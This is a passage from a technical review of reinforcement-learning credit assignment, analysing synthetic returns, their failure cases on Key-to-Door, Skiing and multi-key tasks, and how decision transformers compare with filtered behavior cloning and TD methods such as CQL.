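Raposo and colleagues call this approach state-associative learning. The number the model assigns to a state is that state's synthetic return, which the agent receives as extra reward as soon as it reaches the state.

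### Splitting each reward

The model predicts the reward at step t from the current state and all earlier states of the episode, which the agent keeps in a memory. Training minimizes

( r(t) − b(s(t)) − g(s(t)) Σ c(s(k)) )²

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k < t, and b, g and c are small neural networks.

The baseline b estimates how much of the reward the current state explains on its own. This includes the reward for an apple, because the current state shows the agent picking it up. The contribution c gives each past state a number, and these numbers add up to the part of the reward that depends on the past. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that sum applies at the current step. In Key-to-Door, g should be near 1 at the door and near 0 among the apples. Without a gate, the key's contribution would enter the prediction at every later step, even where the key makes no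 difference.

RUDDER's network predicts the return of a whole episode, so it has to account for the rewards from the apples and the door together. The synthetic returns model predicts each step's reward separately, so at the door it has to predict only the door's reward, and the apples add no noise to that prediction.

### Why c takes only one state

When the agent takes the key, the door is still in the future. A function of both states could estimate how much the key adds at the door, but the agent couldn't compute it until it got there. Since c needs only the present state, the agent can compute it immediately and learn from the new reward

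r̃(t) = α c(s(t)) + β r(t)

where α and β are fixed weights. An ordinary TD agent then learns its policy from r̃. The synthetic return belongs to a state, so an action earns credit by leading to a state with a high c.

This design also suits agents that train on short unrolls. State-associative learning needs only one step's reward and the stored states, so, unlike temporal value transport, it can connect a key and a door that are many unrolls apart. It also avoids running an LSTM over a long sequence, which RUDDER has to do.

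Raposo and colleagues also describe a more general version, which they did not test. It would fit a contribution c(s(k), s(t)) for each pair of states, add up each state's contributions to all later rewards when the episode ends, and train another network to predict that total. Typical distributed training software has no step for this end-of-episode calculation. The gated version avoids the calculation by assuming that each past state matters for only one future state.

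### Letting the current state go first

The loss above doesn't determine how b and c share the work. If both can explain the same part of a reward, any split between them fits equally well. Raposo and colleagues encourage the model to use the current state by giving it a network of its own, and for the Atari game Skiing they go further and split the loss in two:

( r(t) − b(s(t)) )²

( r(t) − b(s(t)) − g(s(t)) Σ c(s(k)) )²

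The second part treats b as fixed, so only the first part trains it. The baseline therefore predicts as much of the reward as it can from the current state, and the past states are used to predict the rest. This makes c an advantage, since it measures how much better or worse a later reward is than the current state alone would predict. Raposo and colleagues used the simpler single loss for their other tasks, where it worked equally well.

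### Synthetic returns in the running example

Suppose that neither the apple states nor the door state shows whether the agent has the key. The reward at the door is 4 or 0, each half of the time, so the best baseline is b(door) = 2. Subtracting it leaves +2 in episodes with the key and −2 in the others. With the gate fully open at the door, the best fit is c = +2 for the state in which the agent has just taken the key and c = −2 for the state in which it has left it behind, which are the true advantages.

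With the single loss, b(door) could also be 0, with contributions of 4 and 0, or 4, with contributions of 0 and −4. In every case, the contributions of taking and leaving the key differ by 4. But the fit determines only the product of g and c, so if the gate were one half, the contributions would be twice as large. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this extra degree of freedom and report that c takes sensible values in practice.

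Two episodes may not be enough to find these numbers. If one has both the key and apples and the other has neither, the apple states predict the door's reward as well as the key does. One episode of each of the four combinations is enough to separate the key's contribution from that of the apples.

The baseline changes as the agent learns. Once the agent takes the key 90% of the time, b(door) is 3.6, so taking the key earns a synthetic return of 0.4 and leaving it earns −3.6. The difference is still 4, so the agent's incentive to take the key is unchanged.

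With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the synthetic return gives the key an immediate advantage of 2 points, compared with the 0.07 that discounting leaves when γ is 0.96. The discounted apple rewards still add noise to the choice. By the same calculation as before, the learner needs about 5 episodes to detect the difference instead of roughly 5,000, assuming the model has already learned c.

### When the current state gives the answer away

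If the door's image shows whether the agent is holding the key, the baseline learns b = 4 for a door seen with the key and b = 0 for a door seen without it. The baseline then accounts for the whole reward, so c is zero everywhere and the new reward is just β times the old one. The agent is back to ordinary TD, with 100 steps between the key and its reward. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* doesn't work through this case, but the result follows from its two-stage loss.

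| What the door shows | b(door) with key | b(door) without key | c, key taken | c, key left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing about the key | 2 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| whether the agent has the key | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is called explaining away, and the two-stage loss guarantees it. With the single loss, c could still learn part of the key's effect, but the loss does not favor that outcome.

The same holds for any fully observed task. If the current state determines the expected reward, as it does in most textbook problems, a good enough baseline leaves only random noise for past states to predict. Long delays and distractor rewards can make such a task hard for TD, but synthetic returns can't help with it. They require that the reason for a later reward can't be inferred from the state where it arrives, and that the baseline network gets little input beyond that state. In most of their experiments,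 Raposo and colleagues gave b only features of the current image, with no memory of earlier ones.

### Chain and Catch

The experiments use IMPALA, an agent whose many copies collect experience in parallel for a single learner. Raposo and colleagues ran it with and without synthetic returns, usually four times each.

The Chain task tests whether a method can assign credit across a gap that TD can't bridge. The agent starts in the middle of a row of 17 states and moves left or right for 10 steps. It then gets 1 point if it has visited a trigger state seven steps to the right of the start, and nothing otherwise. Raposo and colleagues report a 0.8% chance of reaching the trigger with random moves. (Counting the paths gives about 2% for ten moves, and 0.8% for seven or eight.) They set the discount factor to zero for the last transition, so value can't propagate back from the reward.

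The agent with synthetic returns solved Chain reliably, while the plain agent inevitably failed. The synthetic return was high at the trigger state and close to zero elsewhere. The input is a code with 18 entries, one more than the number of states in the row, so the rewarded and unrewarded endings apparently look the same. If they looked different, the baseline alone could predict the reward.

In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch balls falling down a 7 × 7 grid, with 20 balls per episode. The standard game gives a point for each catch, and agents with and without synthetic returns both mastered it. Catch with delayed rewards gives all the points at the last step of the episode. In this version, the agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20 balls within 60 million steps, while the agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million.

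The synthetic return rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss, so it replaced the missing points. The agent with synthetic returns could also use a shorter horizon, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 as in the standard game, while the plain agent did best with 0.99. If a ball takes about seven steps to fall, the first catch comes about 140 steps before the reward, and a discount factor of 0.9 would shrink that reward to less than a millionth. With 40 balls per episode instead of 10, the plain agent did much worse, while the agent with synthetic returns still reached a high score and learned only slightly more slowly.

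Catch suits the model unusually well. The final score is exactly a sum of separate contributions, all paid at one step.

### Key-to-Door and Pong

Catch has no distractor rewards, so Raposo and colleagues also built a grid-world version of Key-to-Door. The agent has 15 steps in the room with the key, 60 steps to collect apples worth 1 point each, and up to 10 steps to reach a door worth 5 points. Both agents learned to collect all the apples, but only the one with synthetic returns learned to open the door consistently. Its synthetic return jumped when it took the key and stayed near zero afterwards, even while it collected apples.

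Two variants test whether the method depends on positive rewards. In the first, opening the door gives no reward but ends a penalty of 1 point per step. The agent learned to open the door. Taking the key still had a positive synthetic return, because c measures an advantage and zero is better than the −1 the agent would otherwise get. In the second, a yellow key leads to a reward of −1, a red key to −2 and no key to −5. The agent learned to take the yellow key.

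In the Atari game Pong, where rewards soon follow the actions that earn them, the two agents learned equally fast. This result and the one from standard Catch suggest that synthetic returns do little harm where they aren't needed, although two simple games aren't enough to rule out harm in other tasks.

### Atari Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021), each step gives a small negative reward proportional to the time it takes, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty that the game applies only at the finish. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps and a random one about 1,300. A low discount factor even encourages the agent to delay finishing, since a later penalty counts for less.

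Raposo and colleagues report that their agent reached human performance on Skiing in under 1.5 billion steps, while plain IMPALA failed to learn. The previous best was Agent57, the first agent to beat the average human score on all 57 standard Atari games, and its best run on Skiing needed 43.5 billion steps. Raposo and colleagues claim a 25-fold improvement and point out that IMPALA lacks Agent57's advanced exploration methods and automatic tuning.

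The published curves show the best 4 of 40 runs in a random search over settings. Many of the others did much worse, even within narrow ranges of settings, and Raposo and colleagues stopped the least promising early. Forty full runs of 1.5 billion steps would have taken 60 billion steps, more than Agent57's best run. The Agent57 figure also comes from its best run, so the comparison isn't clearly unfair. It shows how fast the method can learn Skiing, but a single training run would probably do worse.

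The agent also used β = 0, so it learned only from synthetic returns and ignored the game's own rewards. This removes the small per-step penalty from the reward, unless c happens to capture it. The agent had a reason to pass through gates but no direct reason to hurry. The other tasks used β = 1, so the Skiing experiment tested a different version of the method, which also used a different loss.

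Wang and Ueda mention that the screen shows the number of gates the player hasn't passed. A perfect baseline could predict the final penalty from that counter, and the two-stage loss would then leave nothing for c to predict. The best runs succeeded anyway, so the baseline presumably didn't learn to use the counter. It may have done so in some of the failed runs, which would be simple to check.

### Skiing since 2021

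TD agents have since done better with less experience. Wang and Ueda modified deep Q-learning (DQN) so that training converges even with a discount factor very close to 1. On Skiing they used γ ≈ 0.9998, which leaves 90% of a reward after 500 steps, whereas γ = 0.99 leaves less than 1%. Their agent, C-DQN, beat the human average after 50 million steps (200 million frames, at four frames per step). Standard DQN with the same settings failed completely.

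*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) then improved Agent57 itself. Its agent, MEME, learns action values by bootstrapping and chooses among discount factors up to 0.9997. It reached human level on Skiing with 721 times fewer frames than Agent57. Agent57 needed at most 78 billion frames on any game, so MEME must have needed no more than about 110 million on Skiing.

| Player | Frames of training | Skiing score |
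|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | −4,337 |
| DQN | 200 million | −29,751 |
| C-DQN | 200 million | −3,697 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | −4,289 |
| MEME | 200 million | −3,402 |
| MEME | 1 billion | −3,273 |

The best possible score is reportedly −3,272, so MEME's score is nearly perfect. These results involved some tuning too. Wang and Ueda chose a discount factor to suit Skiing and evaluated their best checkpoints, and Kapturowski and colleagues tuned their settings on eight games, including Skiing. But MEME's average over six runs leaves little doubt that Bellman backups can solve Skiing.

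Skiing has a long delay but no large distractor rewards, so a discount factor close to 1 removes most of the difficulty, as it did in Key-to-Door when the apple reward varied little. Pignatelli and colleagues list Skiing among the Atari tasks suited to testing credit assignment, but success on it is now weak evidence that a method can do something TD can't.

Other researchers avoid the problem by writing a new reward by hand. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that was rewarded for staying between the flags and learned to stand still there. Adding a reward for speed corrected this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls the standard reward malformed and sparse, and replaces it with one based on orientation, speed and changes in the score. Synthetic returns would spare the designer this trial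 and error if they were reliable.

### Two keys and two doors

The gated model assumes that each past state matters for only one future state. If the key opened two doors, one worth 4 points and the other worth 1, the model could fit both rewards by setting the gate to 1 at the first door and 0.25 at the second. But it would then credit the key with 4 points instead of 5. Because the gate can't be negative, the model also has no good way to represent an event that raises one later reward and lowers another.

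The model can also fail on a task that satisfies the assumption. Suppose a red key opens a red door and a blue key opens a blue door, for 4 points each, and the agent takes each key half of the time. Each key now affects the reward at exactly one door. But c doesn't record which door a key belongs to, so whenever the gate opens, the prediction includes the contributions of both keys. A least-squares calculation shows that the model can explain at most half of the variation in the doors' rewards. The error is the same whether the model gives each key half of its true credit or gives the red key full credit and the blue key none.

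The model therefore requires the stronger condition that all the important early events lead to reward at the same later state. This is true of delayed Catch, Chain and the basic Key-to-Door task, and nearly true of Skiing. The condition would fail in most games with several separate goals. The version with pairwise contributions would easily handle two keys and two doors, so the weakness comes from leaving out those contributions rather than from the underlying idea.

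### States that predict the same reward

If several past states predict the same reward, the regression determines only the sum of their contributions. Suppose the apple states show whether the agent has the key, but the door state doesn't. The regression can then assign the key's +2 to the key step, to any apple state, or split it among them in any proportion. Credit near the end of the apple phase does little to help a discounting agent, which has to decide whether to pick up the key up to 100 steps earlier.

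Raposo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, fitting the states one at a time, starting with the earliest. The first state would explain as much of the reward as it could, the second would explain part of what was left, and the current state would come last. In the running example, this would put all the credit on the key step. It would also work when the door shows the key, because the baseline would be fitted after the earlier states.

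State-associative learning is also limited to what the agent has done. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) contrasts it with counterfactual methods, which can also assign credit to actions the agent didn't take.

### Double counting and repeated rewards

With β above zero, the agent may get credit for the same reward twice, once through c and once through TD. Suppose the door is only five steps from the key, and the agent could take 5 points immediately instead of the key. With γ = 0.96, TD values the door's 4 points at 3.26, so the agent should take the 5 points. But with α = 0.5, the synthetic return adds 2 points to the key's value, bringing it to 5.26, so the agent wrongly chooses the key. The immediate 5 points get no such bonus, because the baseline explains them.

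Raposo and colleagues saw no problem with double counting in practice. They argue that with a low discount factor and a long delay, almost none of the reward arrives through TD. That is right for the running example, but double counting matters at intermediate delays, where TD and synthetic returns both carry a substantial share of the reward. RUDDER's guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply at either delay, because synthetic returns change the total reward of an episode.

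The opposite error occurs when a reward recurs. If the key opened three identical doors for 4 points each, it would be worth 12. The model would still credit it with only 4, because c measures what the key adds on a single visit to a door. An agent that relied on c alone wouldn't give up 6 points for the key, although it should. Conversely, the agent collects a state's synthetic return every time it enters that state, even if only the first visit matters. Training partly corrects this by lowering c, because the model counts the contribution twice in an episode with two visits.

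### An independent implementation

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented synthetic returns in *Contrastive Retrospection* to compare with their own method, which learns to recognize the critical steps that successful episodes share and failed ones lack. They used PPO instead of IMPALA and averaged over 10 runs per task. Synthetic returns worked in a grid world where the agent takes a key, waits 85 steps and then leaves through a door. This independent result confirms that synthetic returns can assign credit across a delay, though the waiting room contained no distractor rewards.

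Sun and colleagues then added up to three more keys, each followed by another wait of 85 steps. The agent needed all the keys, and its performance collapsed as their number grew. RUDDER and temporal value transport failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to synthetic returns. An additive model is still poorly suited to this task, because no key has a fixed value when three keys are worth nothing without the fourth. And if the agent can take the last key only after the others, that key predicts the reward perfectly, so the earlier ones may get no credit.

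Synthetic returns also failed on OrangeTree, a 3D task with no distractor rewards. The agent has to pick up a flat object, such as a box or a table, that it can stand on 40 steps later to reach an orange. Sun and colleagues argue that the task is difficult because many different objects work. By contrast, the key in Raposo and colleagues' Key-to-Door is always a single yellow pixel.

Their implementation differs from the original in two ways. The standard gate failed on both the multi-key tasks and OrangeTree, so they replaced its sigmoid with a softmax, which helped on both. They also left out the baseline b, because in their tasks the current state already reveals whether the agent has succeeded, which leaves c nothing to learn under the two-stage loss. Without a baseline, the model has to attribute the reward to past states, but nothing determines which of them should get the credit.

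## Decision transformers: choosing actions by asking for a return

Decision transformers take the desired return as an input and do not change the reward, unlike the three methods described so far. To get good behavior, the user specifies a high return.

### From commands to transformers

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the idea two years before the transformer version. The agent takes a command such as "get this much reward within this many steps" as input and outputs an action, whereas an ordinary agent predicts reward from its actions. Any stretch of past behavior is a correct example of how to get the reward it produced, so the agent can label its own training data afterward. Schmidhuber points out that a single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. The method needs no discount factor because the command includes the time limit.

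*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. The agent begins with random episodes, keeps the best ones and trains on them. Its next commands specify a return between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average. When Srivastava and colleagues moved all the reward in a lunar landing game to the last step, the agent kept much of its performance, while the standard learners became unstable or very slow, or failed outright. The best standard learner, which used 20-step returns, worked with only a few settings. Plain networks were very hard to train to follow commands. Srivastava and colleagues got more reliable results from networks in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes it hard to ignore.

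Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a very similar method at about the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that a mediocre episode is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. Asking for a high advantage instead of a high return worked better, but it required a value function, which they fitted with TD. Both versions performed much worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

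Chen and colleagues dropped the time limit from the command, replaced the small network with a transformer and trained it on recorded episodes only.

### What the model reads and predicts

The model reads an episode as a sequence with three tokens per step:

R̂(1), s(1), a(1), R̂(2), s(2), a(2), …

Here R̂(t) is the return-to-go from step t, which the training program computes after the episode ends. The model's input is the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 30 for most of the Atari games, and for Key-to-Door the input covered the whole episode. Each kind of token has its own layer, which converts the token to a fixed-length vector, and the model adds a learned embedding of the time step to that vector.

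The transformer is causal, which means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model predicts a(t) at the position of s(t), so it has the current return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier in the window, but not the action it has to predict. For discrete actions, the loss at each step is

−log P( a(t) | R̂(t), s(t), earlier tokens )

and for continuous actions it is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Training averages the loss over all steps. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting states or returns didn't improve performance.

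At test time no future exists from which to compute a return-to-go, so the user supplies one:

1. Choose a target return and give it to the model with the first state.
2. Carry out the action the model predicts.
3. Subtract the reward received from the target.
4. Add the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence, and go back to step 2.

In the running example, a user would ask for a return of 14. Taking the key gives no reward, so the target stays at 14. Collecting 10 points from the apples lowers it to 4, and opening the door lowers it to 0. If the apples give nothing, the agent reaches the door with a target of 14, a combination that never occurs in the data.

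Most of these return tokens may be unnecessary. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the difference between two successive returns-to-go is just the reward received in between, so only the latest one gives information about the future. Their version removes the return tokens from the sequence and uses the latest return-to-go to adjust the transformer's output just before it predicts the action. This shortens the input by a third, and the new version scored significantly higher than the original on simulated robots. They assume that past rewards reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the observations and actions already show.

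### Where the credit assignment happens

By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model would choose action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where R is the return requested and all the probabilities on the right describe the data. The first factor is how often the recorded agent took the action. The fraction compares how often the return R followed that action with how often it followed the state in general. An action becomes more likely than in the data if it makes the requested return more likely. With few enough states, no network would be needed. Srivastava and colleagues give a version that simply counts the recorded cases with the same state, time limit and return, and takes the share in which the agent chose the action.

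For a request of 14 in the running example, the probability of taking the key is ½ × ½ / ¼ = 1.

| Return requested | How often it follows taking the key | How often it follows leaving the key | Probability that the model takes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The key's value of 4 points doesn't appear in this calculation. The model doesn't assign credit scores to actions, and the preference for high returns comes entirely from the user.

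Distractor rewards weaken the match. Suppose the apples could give any whole number of points from 0 to 10, all equally likely. A return of 8 could then mean 8 points from apples, or 4 from apples and 4 from the door. The fraction in the formula is 1 for both actions, so the model takes the key as often as the recorded agent did. If that was one episode in a hundred, the model also takes it one time in a hundred, although the key is worth 4 points. Only requests for 11 to 14 points require taking the key.

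The fraction could serve as explicit credit. Srivastava and colleagues mention that Harutyunyan and colleagues defined a very similar conditional probability in 2019 and used it to improve policy gradient estimates. A decision transformer learns the product of the two factors without separating them.

Attention can't connect the key to the door's reward, although Chen and colleagues write that transformers can "perform credit assignment directly via self-attention". When the model decides whether to take the key, the door is still in the future and the causal mask hides it. The only information from the future is the return-to-go, a plain sum like the returns in a Monte Carlo estimate. At the door, the model can attend to the moment when it took the key, but this memory only helps it choose its action at the door and doesn't affect the earlier choice.

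Later experiments support the same conclusion. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained decision transformers on Robomimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks. In one setting, the recorded episodes lasted 150 steps and gave a reward only on success. The model received only one time step at a time, so it couldn't attend to earlier steps, but it still succeeded in 88% of attempts on average.

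Chen and colleagues show attention concentrating on taking the key and reaching the door, but in a modified model that predicts the return as well as the actions. This model updates its estimate of the chance of success during an episode, much as RUDDER's network does, but they didn't use these estimates to train the policy.

### When all the reward comes at the end

If an episode gives its whole reward at the last step, the return-to-go is the same at every step, so the return token labels the whole episode. If that reward is either 1 or 0, asking for a return of 1 means asking the model to predict what the agent did in successful episodes.

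Filtered behavior cloning, a much simpler alternative, trains a network to imitate only the best episodes. Chen and colleagues included it as a comparison, calling it percentile behavior cloning, or %BC. With a success-or-failure reward, both methods are trained to estimate the same probabilities, P(a | s, success). The only difference is that the decision transformer also trains on the failures, which may help it learn something general about the task or may just take up capacity.

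Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of Key-to-Door with a success-or-failure reward, using episodes of random actions as data. They compared the decision transformer mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a TD method for recorded data that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions the data doesn't cover. The table gives success rates.

| Method | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
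|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Filtered behavior cloning | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Behavior cloning on all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time, so filtered cloning must have learned from only about 31 episodes in the smaller dataset and 310 in the larger. CQL barely improved with ten times as much data, which suggests a lack of data wasn't its main problem. Chen and colleagues blame the long distance over which CQL has to carry values back.

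The formula predicts the near tie between the top two methods. The experiment is good evidence that sorting episodes by outcome can work where backups fail, but it gives no reason to prefer a transformer, or even to ask for a return. It also leaves out half of the original problem, because the middle room is empty in this version. The reward is still delayed, but there are no apples to obscure it.

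The second test used Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with all the reward moved to the last step. The data came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded episodes. The "medium" data come from a half-trained agent, the "medium-replay" data from everything an agent did while training to that level, and the "medium-expert" data from a mixture of half-trained and expert agents. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert.

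| Data | Decision transformer, delayed | CQL, delayed | Filtered cloning | Decision transformer, original reward | CQL, original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.3 | 9.0 | 102.6 | 107.6 | 111.0 |
| Medium | 60.7 | 5.2 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| Medium-replay | 78.5 | 2.0 | 70.6 | 82.7 | 48.6 |

Filtered cloning has only one column because moving rewards within an episode doesn't change which episodes are best. Delaying the rewards lowered the decision transformer's score slightly, while CQL lost almost all of its score.

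CQL's performance collapsed less severely when Bhargava and colleagues repeated the test. With delayed rewards on Hopper, their CQL scored 42 on medium-expert data, 74 on medium and 83 on medium-replay, slightly beating the decision transformer on the last two. On a second robot, Walker, it scored only 19 to 29, while the decision transformer scored 71 to 109. Delayed rewards do hurt CQL, but how much depends heavily on the robot and the implementation.

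The delayed test also handicaps TD for a reason unrelated to the distance between action and reward. The final reward is the sum of everything earned so far, but the robot's final state doesn't include that sum, so no value function of the current state can be correct. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a maze task, Maze2D, whose sparse reward depends only on the current state. CQL scored 19.9 on it and the decision transformer 6.7. They attribute the reversal to trajectory stitching, which mazes require and decision transformers do badly, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the delay either.

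### Which ingredient matters

A decision transformer combines a request for a return, a long memory and a particular network. Several studies have taken it apart.

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) removed the transformer and the memory. Their network has two hidden layers and takes only the current state and the requested return as input. It averaged 54.7 over twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, compared with 57.0 for the decision transformer and 56.2 for filtered cloning. They had to choose the network's size and regularization carefully to get this result, which may explain why earlier attempts with small networks did worse.

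Emmons and colleagues also corrected a comparison with CQL, a TD method. They note that Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an older version of the datasets with known faults. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on the repaired version, its average over the nine datasets common to both papers rose from 63.9 to 80.6. The decision transformer averages 74.7 on these datasets, so the TD method scores higher with ordinary, frequent rewards.

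Emmons and colleagues then varied the requested return on Walker's medium-expert data. Asking for 100 produced about 70, and asking for 110 produced about 105. The policy could reproduce the half-trained agent or the expert, but nothing in between. They concluded that the policy was in effect imitating a subset of the episodes without an explicit filter.

The choice of network matters in some tasks, but the transformer is not always better. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the transformer with an LSTM and trained both to keep a pendulum upright. On one simulated pendulum, the LSTM scored 985 out of 1,000 and the transformer 455. In Atari games, however, Chen and colleagues found that a long history of past steps helps a great deal. Cutting the window to one step lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from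 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They suggest that the history lets the model identify which of the many recorded policies it is continuing.

In the pendulum experiments, the requested return had no visible effect on the return obtained. Siebenborn and colleagues ask whether the return tokens are needed. The tokens make no difference if every recorded episode has the same return, because the fraction in the formula is then always 1 and the model can only copy the data. The researchers' expert data for the two balancing tasks is close to this case, since the returns hardly vary.

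Bhargava and colleagues more directly tested the effect of requesting a return. They compared the decision transformer with two alternatives: the same transformer without return tokens, and ordinary behavior cloning with a simple feedforward network. All three saw one step at a time. The machine-generated data mix good and bad attempts, whereas the human data come from one skilled operator. The table gives success rates in percent.

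| Task and data | Feedforward network, no return | Transformer, no return | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-generated, sparse reward | 65.3 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine-generated, sparse reward | 64.7 | 48.7 | 92.8 |
| Can, skilled human | 95.3 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Square, skilled human | 78.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 |

Adding the return raised success by 18 and 44 percentage points on the mixed data and by less than 2 on the human data. The transformer gave no consistent benefit, and on the Square task it did much worse than the simpler network. Most of the decision transformer's advantage over plain imitation on these tasks therefore comes from the return, which distinguishes episodes that went well from those that didn't.

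### Sparse rewards and filtered cloning

The main comparison by Bhargava and colleagues gave decision transformers their strongest support. On nine D4RL datasets, moving all reward to the last step lowered CQL's average score from 83.6 to 40.8, but the decision transformer's only from 77.5 to 76.6. Behavior cloning on all episodes scored 38.7. They concluded that the decision transformer is the best of these three methods when rewards are sparse and the data are poor, but the three did not include filtered cloning.

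In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) followed the same setup but added a small feedforward network trained to imitate the best 10% of episodes. They also trained a decision transformer on the same 10%.

| Data, reward at last step | CQL | Decision transformer | Filtered cloning | Decision transformer on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
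| Medium | 43.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Medium-replay | 49.0 | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Medium-expert | 29.4 | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| Average | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

Filtered cloning outperformed the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets. On two Robomimic tasks with a success-or-failure reward, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the decision transformer. It also had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

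These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the lead on D4RL comes entirely from the medium-replay data, so the results don't establish that filtered cloning is better. They still undercut the claim that decision transformers are especially good at delayed rewards, because a method with no return input and no memory did at least as well. Omori and colleagues also attribute this to the return token acting only as a label. The decision transformer did slightly worse on the filtered data than on all the data, so it probably either learned something from the poor episodes or overfitted when it had fewer episodes to train on.

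The gap was much wider in an earlier test on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot is rewarded only when it reaches a goal in a maze. Emmons and colleagues report an average score of 41.4 for filtered cloning and 19.8 for the decision transformer. In the four medium and large mazes, filtered cloning scored between 28 and 42 and the decision transformer scored at most 1. The two methods have the same target here too, so the difference must lie in how well they learned it. Successes are scarce in the larger mazes, and a network trained mostly on failures may never learn to respond to the label. But Emmons and colleagues tuned filtered cloning thoroughly and ran the decision transformer with its default settings, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

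Filtering does badly when data are scarce. On Atari, Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the recorded play, and filtering leaves even less. In Breakout, the decision transformer scored 267.5, while imitating the best 10% of that data scored 28.5 and imitating the best 40% scored 108.2. In Pong, the decision transformer scored 106.1 and imitating the best 40% scored 72.7. These results are a good reason for Omori and colleagues to limit their doubts, as they do, to robotic tasks in which the agent receives the state directly rather than as images.

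The user must also choose a cutoff for filtered cloning and a target return for the decision transformer. Chen and colleagues object that the best cutoff can be found only by trying policies in the environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid. But Emmons and colleagues had to tune the target return for each task, so asking for a return doesn't avoid this problem. For a success-or-failure reward, both choices are obvious.

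Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also compared decision transformers with TD methods and found mixed results. They used Ant, another simulated four-legged robot. In their sparse-reward version, the best quarter of episodes earned 1 and the rest earned 0. Besides CQL, they tested implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions that the data don't contain.

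| Data, sparse reward | Decision transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
| Medium-expert | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| Expert | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 |

The decision transformer was clearly ahead only on the medium-expert data, where it also did far better than with the original frequent reward (90.2). A likely reason is that the sparse reward already filters the data. Half of the data come from an expert, so the best quarter should be almost all expert episodes, and asking for a return of 1 amounts to imitating them. A comparison with filtered cloning would have been the natural way to check this, but Caunhye and Jeewa didn't include one.

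### Where the method stands in 2026

The decision transformer remains a common starting point for research on learning from recorded data. Omori and colleagues counted more than 2,000 citations by June 2025, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents sequence modeling alongside offline reinforcement learning. However, the original version now serves mainly as a baseline for other methods.

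Some successors simplify the decision transformer, as Wang and colleagues do, but many others bring back the values it was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues list versions that use Q-learning to relabel the data, take a requested advantage instead of a return, add a critic during training or use a value function as a guide. Omori and colleagues single out the Q-value regularized decision transformer of 2024, which adds learned action values to the sequence model and, by their account, consistently beats both standard decision transformers and classical value-based methods on D4RL. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) also uses action values to guide models that take a requested return. When those values are learned by TD, training again includes Bellman backups.

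## When asking for a high return fails: luck, missing data and stitching

A decision transformer repeats what the recorded agent did in episodes with the requested return. In the running example, the result therefore depends oddly on the request.

| Return requested | What the model does | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | takes the key | 9 |
| 10 | leaves the key | 5 |
| 4 | takes the key | 9 |
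| 0 | leaves the key | 5 |

Asking the model for 4 points yields 9 on average, while asking for 10 yields 5. Every recorded agent with a return of 10 left the key behind and then happened to find apples. The model can copy the decision to leave the key, but finding apples still depends on chance. Training on returns can't separate luck from skill because each return adds the two together.

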